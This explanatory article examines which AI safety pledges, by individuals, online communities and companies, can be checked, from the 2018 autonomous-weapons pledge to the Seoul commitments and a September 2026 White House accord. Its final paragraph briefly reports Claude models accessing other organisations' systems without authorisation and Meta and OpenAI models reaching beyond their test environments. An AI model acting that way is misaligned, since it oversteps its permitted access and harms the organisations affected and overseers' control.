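# Verifiable commitments to AI safety by individuals and organisations

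## What counts as a commitment to AI safety

A commitment to AI safety is a promise to develop or use artificial intelligence in a way that limits the harm it can do, or not to build certain kinds of AI at all. The possible harms range from biased decisions and loss of privacy to mass-casualty weapons and AI systems that evade human control. Companies that train AI models have made the best-known commitments, but individual researchers, online communities and other bodies make them too.

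A declaration is a public statement of values or intentions, whether or not it binds its maker to any act. A commitment is a declaration that its maker will do, or refrain from doing, something in the future. A commitment is verifiable if its wording and the arrangements around it allow someone else to determine whether the maker kept it.

### Beliefs, calls on others and commitments

People use the word "pledge" for quite different kinds of statement. An open letter might contain these three sentences: "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe." "Governments should prohibit AI that improves itself without human oversight." "We will not build such AI." A useful test is to ask whose conduct could break each one.

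Only "We will not build such AI" is a commitment, because it is the only sentence the signatories could break through their own conduct. The sentence about catastrophe is a statement of belief, so a person who signs it and then takes a job training the most powerful models has broken no promise. The sentence about governments is a call for others to act, so a company that signs it and keeps building self-improving AI until a government prohibits this has still acted consistently with it.

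In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle supplied a theory for this division. He sorted utterances by their point into five classes, three of which match the sentences in the letter. Statements commit a speaker to the truth of something, directives are attempts to get a hearer to act, and "commissives", such as promises and vows, commit the speaker to a future course of action. Searle explained the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down whatever he takes. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man took pork chops, the detective can correct the mistake by changing the word. But if the shopper's list has "bacon" on it and he comes home with pork chops, changing the list corrects nothing. Similarly, a signatory who changes their mind about the dangers of AI can honestly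 revise a statement of belief, but a company that promised to test a model and then released it untested cannot correct that by deleting the promise.

Searle also removed "intend" from an earlier list of verbs for making promises, because intending is a state of mind and not something a speaker does by speaking. AI pledges often use the word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the commitments that the White House secured from 15 AI companies in 2023. In the text of those commitments, the companies "intend" to follow them until regulations on the same issues come into force.

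### From principles to verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that these principles did not give outsiders an adequate way to hold developers to account. The principles were not binding, it was often unclear what actions they called for, and outsiders could seldom see enough to check whether a developer's conduct matched them. The report drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust manufacturers because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, rather than because of the manufacturers' publicity about safety. The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Several of its 59 authors worked at OpenAI and Google, so some of the criticism came from inside the companies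 concerned.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" calls for developers to make "verifiable claims", defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely the statements are to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof. Verifiable claims are also a broader category than verifiable commitments, since a claim may be about the present, for example that a cloud service is secure.

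Their sample claims differ widely. In one, the developer promises to follow data usage rules it has already specified, which an auditor could check against its records. In another, the developer promises not to create or sell AI systems "intended to cause harm", which depends on the developer's own intentions. The vaguest is "Broadly, we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", and a developer could probably defend almost any act under that wording.

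Brundage and colleagues sorted the means of supporting claims into three groups:

- **Institutional mechanisms** shape people's incentives and make their behaviour more visible. The report concentrated on audits by third parties, "red team" exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for those who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents.
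- **Software mechanisms** provide evidence about a particular AI system. They include audit trails, which record how a developer built and ran the system, research into how models arrive at their outputs, and machine-learning methods that protect personal data.
- **Hardware mechanisms** concern the computers. The authors proposed security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses, and public funding of computing power so that academics can test what industry claims.

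They also argued that a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking care has a reason to cut corners, so checkable claims could help companies that would prefer to be careful. The authors still saw some value in principles, because a published principle is at least a standard that the developer has conceded is fair. They did not think checking would be enough, since some important claims cannot be verified, and governments and standards bodies would still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

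Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still concedes the original complaint. When it introduced *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it wrote that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It published figures on its use of AI in research, its oversight of AI agents and its allocation of computing power, and said it planned to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems.

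### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Much of the record since 2020 concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Because a computing threshold can become outdated as the technology changes, California's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

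A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks typically make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action once a stated condition is met. For instance, a developer might promise to withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has put certain safeguards in place. Under the California law, large frontier developers must publish such a framework and comply with it.

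### The parts of a full commitment

A full commitment specifies who promises, what act they promise, under what condition, by when, what evidence will show it, who checks, and what follows a breach. Take a pledge by an invented company, Tarn AI:

"From 1 March 2027, Tarn AI will not release any model that scores above 20 per cent on the Marlow test of biological-weapons knowledge. Tarn will publish each model's score and the full test record on the day of release. The Ashby Institute will repeat the test and rule on whether Tarn has kept this promise. If it rules against Tarn, Tarn will withdraw the model within seven days."

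| Part | In Tarn's pledge | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Tarn AI | The pledge reads "the industry will not release...". A partner firm releases Tarn's model, and nobody can say whether Tarn broke its word. |
| What act | No release | Tarn promises to "take care" with high-scoring models. It releases one with a warning label and calls that care. |
| Condition | A score above 20 per cent | Tarn promises not to release "dangerous" models. It considers its new model safe and its critics do not. |
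| By when | From 1 March 2027 | A high-scoring model comes out in April. Tarn replies that the promise has not yet taken effect. |
| Evidence | The score and the test record | Tarn announces that it kept the promise, and readers have nothing to compare with the announcement. |
| Who checks | The Ashby Institute | Experts read the test record and disagree about whether Tarn ran the test properly. The dispute never ends. |
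| What follows a breach | Withdrawal within seven days | The institute finds a breach, and the model stays on sale. |

Real pledges have similar gaps. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which the text illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2, among others. A company had promised nothing about its next model if that model fell short of the frontier. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

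In September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It had no deadlines until more than two months later, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what would count as empowering them. To score the companies, the researchers had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and they awarded a point where a company's own public documents showed that the answer was yes. A zero meant that they had found no sufficient document. This did not establish a breach, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that secured its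 models well but published nothing about it could receive the same zero as a company that did nothing.

Naming a checker matters even when the evidence is public, because people can interpret the same evidence differently. Searle observed that institutions have judges and umpires because arguments over facts must eventually end in a decision. An external auditor is a person or body outside an organisation with the access needed to judge whether it does what it said it would. Such an auditor can settle disputes about a commitment, provided that its maker and the public accept the ruling.

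The same parts apply outside companies. An engineer who promises never to work on autonomous weapons has named a person and an act, and their employment history provides some of the evidence. When an online community makes a promise, it is harder to tell who is promising, because members come and go and "we" may not refer to anyone in particular.

### Checking, enforcing and being safe

Even if Tarn's pledge named no consequence for a breach, a reader could still check whether Tarn had kept it. Checking means finding out whether the maker did what it promised, while enforcing means penalising or stopping a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments or third parties could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, makes the same distinction and gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance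 and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the states decide how to respond.

Verifiable commitments may do very little if nobody can enforce them. Brundage and colleagues noted that some arms control treaties provide for verification but that none has an outside authority to force compliance. They cited the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons, which met with minimal consequences despite a widely supported ban. Verification is still useful without enforcement, because a breach has to be detected before anyone can respond to it. A few technical devices would both verify compliance and prevent breaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses one example, tamper-proof chips that would block forbidden computations.

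Keeping a commitment does not guarantee safety. Tarn could honour its pledge in full even if the 20 per cent limit was far too lenient, or if the real danger lay in its models' skill at cyberattacks, which the Marlow test does not measure. The same could happen under the California law, which requires a large frontier developer to describe the thresholds at which it would consider a capability dangerous and to comply with its own framework, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. A developer with lax thresholds can therefore comply in full, although publication lets critics see how lax they are.

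In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt the same limits, defined by "pretraining loss" together with other measures, and promise to stop at each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how AI behaves. Pretraining loss indicates how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training, and a lower figure is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer bound only by a limit on loss could therefore keep its promise while reinforcement learning made its models more capable and perhaps more dangerous.

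## Pledges by individuals and online communities

Tens of thousands of people have signed public texts about AI. Of five especially well-known texts, only the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons commits its signatories to anything. The other four are the Asilomar principles of 2017, a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a 2026 letter by staff of AI companies.

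### Beliefs and calls on others

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, developed the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) with participants at a conference at Asilomar, California. The principles now have 5,720 signatures. Almost all of the principles use the word "should". Teams that develop AI, for instance, "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Critics can fairly point out that a signatory whose team cuts corners has fallen short of a standard they endorsed, but the signatory never promised to leave the team, report it or take any other specific action. The principle that an arms race in autonomous weapons "should be avoided" is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify who should avoid it.

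The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. Because the statement expresses a belief and contains no promise, they did not break it when their companies later trained far more powerful models. The Center, a non-profit research and advocacy group, wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them, neither of which required a promise.

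The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls on others to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, explained that superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories did not promise to stay out of superintelligence research in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute was showing 134,015 by August 2026.

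"Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter of 28 July 2026, came from people with far more direct influence over the technology. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, its 1,324 signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing the automated development of AI. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Experts told Nolan that a company acting alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. That explains why the signatories addressed a government, but not why they left out a conditional promise, such as one from Amodei to slow Anthropic down once the tools existed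 and rivals had agreed to use them.

Staff have also addressed their own employers. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies called on the companies to commit to four principles, including not punishing criticism about risks. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. Nearly 900 people eventually signed the letter, which did not commit them to resign or do anything else if their leaders allowed these uses.

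Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 campaign fronted by popular video creators, has a link marked "Skip to the pledge" that leads to a petition. Signatories "call for a global slowdown through international agreements", and the organisers plan to deliver the signatures to lawmakers.

### The 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agree that no machine should decide to take a human life. They call on governments to create laws against weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Because such laws do not yet exist, they promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

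At the launch in July 2018, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted as signatories more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures. It has no designated checker and no stated consequence for a breach. Nobody appears to have followed up the signatories systematically, so the share who kept their word is unknown. The available evidence is limited to a few disputes about famous signatories.

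The most detailed account concerns Google. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Fortune (2026) reported. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had campaigned against the deal internally, described the episode in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner named several senior Google signatories of the 2018 pledge, including Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In Turner's view, they could not stay without breaking their promise, because they were building AI for a military that wanted to use it in autonomous weapons, and Google had signed away its ability to restrict how it was used.

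Turner considered the defence that failing to prohibit a use differs from supporting it, and replied that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Turner also acknowledged that Google had apparently withdrawn from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. The disagreement is over what "support" means in the pledge. It could cover anyone who improves a general-purpose model that an army may put into a weapon, or only help directed at the weapon itself. Under the narrower reading, a researcher who works on Gemini for ordinary customers has kept the pledge. Nobody has the role of deciding which reading applies. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argued that a signatory in this position should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or resign.

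Dean left Google in August 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the news broke minutes after Hassabis told staff he was giving up the post of chief executive to become chairman. Turner then added a note to the essay crediting Dean with honouring the pledge, but conceded that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Outsiders therefore know that Dean signed, stayed for about three months after the deal and then left, but not whether he was belatedly keeping his promise or left for unrelated reasons.

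Elon Musk's case looks more like a breach, though it too depends on a definition. Musk signed the pledge in 2018. In February 2026 his companies SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* treated this as a reversal and cited reports that the drones would have offensive uses. Musk could answer that a human is in charge of a swarm that acts on spoken orders. The strength of that defence depends on which decisions are left to the drones after an order is given, which is hard to check because the contest is secret.

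### Personal promises with an observable act

A promise is easier to judge when keeping it requires something that other people can see. In 2018, dozens of AI and robotics researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its reported work with a defence firm (Meyer, 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*). They refused to collaborate with it until it gave assurances about autonomous weapons. KAIST denied working on killer robots and promised not to research autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The boycott was a personal commitment with a clear condition, and KAIST would have noticed if the researchers had broken it by continuing to visit.

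In the Never Again pledge of December 2016, more than 2,800 technology workers refused to help the US government build databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin. They promised to resign rather than comply if their employers forced them to take part. The pledge concerned data rather than AI in particular. A signatory's employment record would show whether they had stayed with their employer, but not what the employer had asked them to do. No published study establishes how many signatories had to choose between complying and resigning.

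Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, six weeks after news of the deal, and published the reasons. Anyone can confirm the date, and giving up a well-paid job is hard to dismiss as talk. But most people who refuse work for reasons of conscience do it less visibly, by turning down an assignment or never applying for a post. Unless they or their employers speak about it, outsiders cannot tell them apart from people who were never asked.

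Pledges to donate wealth state a figure. In January 2026, all seven co-founders of Anthropic pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). With each founder's wealth estimated at $3.7 billion, this would come to about $21 billion. To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know the deadline for giving the money, how to value shares whose price may change severalfold, and whether a transfer to the donor's own foundation counts. The pledge also concerns only what the founders do with the proceeds of AI, so whether they keep it would not show how carefully they build AI.

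In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a draft Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners, adapted from a modern version of the doctors' oath. Doctors need a licence, which a medical board can revoke, but in most countries anyone may train an AI model, so a developer who broke such an oath could keep working. Professional societies come closest to imposing a sanction. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, treats violations of its code of ethics as inconsistent with membership, but developers can leave it, or never join, with little effect on their careers. There is no public record of how people who have taken AI oaths behaved afterwards.

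### Who can promise on behalf of an online community

An online community can make a promise only if it has a procedure for turning its members' views into a group decision, and many communities have none. LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk since 2009, has user accounts and moderators but no way for its users to make a joint commitment. A popular post that begins "we will not build" commits its author and perhaps the people who sign it, but not the thousands who read it, voted for it or joined later.

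Communities that build AI have more reason to organise. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to make open versions of large language models. In 2023 its leaders set up a non-profit institute. The institute can sign contracts, and its leaders can decide what its employees work on, but its promises do not bind Discord volunteers who work elsewhere.

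The BigScience workshop, in which more than 1,000 researchers built the language model BLOOM, published an ethical charter of shared values, including openness, inclusivity and responsibility. It also released the model in 2022 under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which forbids uses such as spreading falsehoods to harm people or giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the restrictions too.

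The licence covers latecomers, because every new user accepts its terms as a condition of using the model. But it binds the people who receive BLOOM, while the charter, which concerns the people who made it, is mostly a statement of values. Compliance with the licence is also hard to observe. Someone who runs the model on their own computer to write medical advice leaves no trace that BigScience could find, and there is no public count of how many users follow the terms.

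Debian, a volunteer project that has produced a free operating system since 1993, shows how a community with changing membership can bind itself. Its Social Contract sets out what the project promises its users. Applicants must agree to uphold the contract in their Debian work, and existing members vouch for each applicant's identity by signing the applicant's cryptographic key. Changing the contract takes a three-to-one majority in a vote of the members. Newcomers therefore know what they are promising, and a brief influx of people cannot easily vote the contract away. The contract does not cover AI safety, but an AI collective could copy the procedure.

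A voting rule has no effect if the vote is never held. In February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over its refusal to permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In a version of *Why I left Google DeepMind* written before Dean's departure, Turner described trying to get the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to respond. At the association's conference in Paris, its leaders said they would poll members on a statement supporting Anthropic. If two-thirds were in favour, the computer scientist Stuart Russell would sign for the association; otherwise he would sign as an individual. Officials invited non-members to join, and Turner paid the $75 membership fee in order to vote.

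Turner says that neither the poll nor a statement followed. This is only one side's account, and Russell had said that the poll depended on there being time before the Pentagon's deadline. Another weakness of the plan was that if people can join on the day of a vote, the result may depend more on who heard about it first than on what the members think.

The owner of a long-standing pseudonymous account has some reason to keep a promise made under that name, because the account has a reputation to lose. But nobody can compare the promise with the owner's conduct at work without knowing who the owner is. Of 1,134 people on an early list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", 267 were anonymous, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. This matters little for a petition as long as the organisers know who the signatories are, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers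 urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described them as verified. If the letter had been a promise to refuse certain work, the public could not have checked whether those 267 people kept it.

If signatures are not verified, a pledge may list people who never agreed to it. The sign-up form for the 2018 weapons pledge asks for a full name. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems briefly carried false signatures, including ones in the names of Altman and China's president, Xi Jinping. Two months later, the organisers of the extinction statement made signatories confirm their work email addresses and still had to check doubtful entries by hand. These checks slowed publication, and some supporters complained that their names were missing.

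### Whether individuals keep public pledges

No study has measured how often people keep promises about AI safety. The best available evidence comes from charitable giving, teenagers' sexual abstinence pledges and an experiment with a code of ethics.

The Giving Pledge is the closest precedent for the promise by Anthropic's founders. Its signatories, most of them billionaires, promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lifetimes or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) counted 256 individuals, couples and families who had signed. It found that one living couple among the 57 original signatories, John and Laura Arnold, had already given away half their wealth (Fortune, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that most signatories had become far richer since joining, and that most of their donations had gone to private foundations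 and donor-advised funds, which can hold money for years before passing it to a working charity.

The living signatories have not broken the pledge, since it lets them wait until they die to give. Those who have died are a fairer test, and about 36 per cent of the original signatories in that group met the target. George Soros never signed but has given away an estimated 76 per cent of his fortune. So people can give on that scale without signing, and a signature does not reliably show that they will. The fortunes of Anthropic's founders are also growing fast, so any share they promise to give is worth more each year they delay.

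Members of Giving What We Can, most of whom earn ordinary salaries, pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income every year. In the mid-2010s the organisation estimated that roughly one member in twenty left or stopped responding each year. If that rate held steady, about 60 per cent would remain after ten years. The estimate is imprecise because members report their own donations, and those who stop reporting may still be giving. These results probably apply best to promises that people must renew through regular, recorded acts. They probably apply less well to a promise never to build a certain weapon, because the person who made it has no yearly occasion to notice that they have drifted away from it.

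People who keep a pledge might have behaved the same way without it, so a high rate of keeping would not prove that the pledge had an effect. Janet Rosenbaum's *Patient Teenagers?* (2009) addressed this problem for virginity pledges in the United States. Rosenbaum took adolescents from a national survey who had neither had sex nor pledged in 1995. She matched 289 who had pledged by the following year with 645 who had not but had been similar beforehand, including in religious belief and attitudes to sex. Five years later, the two groups did not differ in premarital sex or sexually transmitted infections. Pledgers were less likely to have used birth control, and 82 per cent of them denied ever having pledged.

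Teenagers making a promise about private life, often with adults encouraging them, differ greatly from professionals signing a public text about their work. Signatories of the weapons pledge would find it harder to deny having signed, because their names are on a website. Matching is still needed, because a count of AI researchers who signed and then stayed out of weapons work would be little evidence of the pledge's effect without a comparison group of similar researchers who never signed.

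Some small, specific promises change behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Commitment and Behavior Change* (2013), Katie Baca-Motes and colleagues asked hotel guests at check-in to commit to reusing their towels and gave them a lapel pin as a token. Those guests were over 25 per cent more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse. However, they had to remember the promise for only a few days, and keeping it took almost no effort. A researcher who promises to give up a career if their employer sells AI for weapons has a much harder promise to keep, perhaps years later.

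The most direct evidence on whether professional codes change decisions comes from *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), which observed no effect. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their answers with those of a control group. The decisions were hypothetical and the participants had not sworn to follow the code, so an oath taken in front of colleagues might do more. But the result gives little reason to expect AI developers to decide differently merely because they have a code of ethics in front of them.

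## Pledges by companies and other organisations

AI companies can promise to test every model before release or to withhold one from the public, which individual engineers cannot do. Since 2023, companies have made such promises in four main joint documents.

| Text | Who promised | Main promises | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, and a 16th in 2024 | Eight measures, including tests before release | None | Nobody | None |
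| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and abandon any model whose risks stay too high | February 2025, for the framework | Nobody | None |
| September 2026 accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside audit and board oversight | None until December 2026 | An outside auditor, for the controls only | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Disclose risks, and be able to shut models down | None | National authorities and independent evaluators, in general terms | None |

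### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first round of commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

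The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Test models before major public releases, partly with independent experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, bias and the ability of a model to copy itself.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies, through a forum that the companies would set up or join.
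3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model.
4. Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report unsafe behaviour.
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests.
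7. Give priority to research on societal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can see whether a company runs a bounty scheme or has published a report, but not who inside the company has access to the weights or how hard its testers tried to make a model misbehave. The promise about watermarks covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermark, and there is no deadline for developing it. Companies that already hoped to sell AI to hospitals and energy firms have to do little to meet the eighth commitment.

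It is also unclear when the commitments end, because the text does not specify whose regulations would replace them. Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On that basis, the promises still stand. But a signatory could argue that the European Union's AI Act or California's law had already replaced them.

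### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came out of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Nine of the 16 original signatories had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu AI of China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

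Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable, and how it would keep its models below them. If safeguards could not do this, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government's announcement of the agreement.

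Keeping that promise could mean abandoning a model after spending heavily on training it. But the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It agreed to take advice on thresholds from trusted bodies, including its home government, only "as appropriate". The promise not to develop a model is also harder to apply than the promise not to release one. A company can't test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained, so in practice "not develop" has to mean stopping partway through.

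The signatories also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. They did not appoint anyone to judge whether they had done so. Four more companies joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar promises through a national industry alliance.

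### What the safety frameworks contain

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to an updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so eight of the 20 signatories were still without a framework by METR's count. METR identified nine common elements:

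| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would pose a severe risk | 9 |
| Security of weights | How it will prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
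| Full elicitation | How its tests will avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who will oversee the framework, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Company frameworks varied in how fully they included the Seoul promise to abandon a model whose risks could not be managed. In METR's count, six companies had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. Some developers have since weakened their frameworks.

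In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

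Companies set these thresholds against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021. Meta considers how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a new model gives a novice the same help as a rival's model that is already free to download. OpenAI would count all the help beyond the tools of 2021, while Meta could argue under its wording that the attacker could have got the help elsewhere. So two companies could release equally dangerous models, and only one would have crossed its own threshold.

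### The September 2026 accord

The September 2026 accord grew out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, drew this account from reports by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support, and two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that he and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

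President Trump and six companies signed. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies, which had both made the White House and Seoul commitments, did not sign.

Reports give the document different titles. Stan calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as do Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

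The accord has four steps, which the Free Press Journal quoted at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
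2. **An internal team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking followed a series of incidents at three of the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety.

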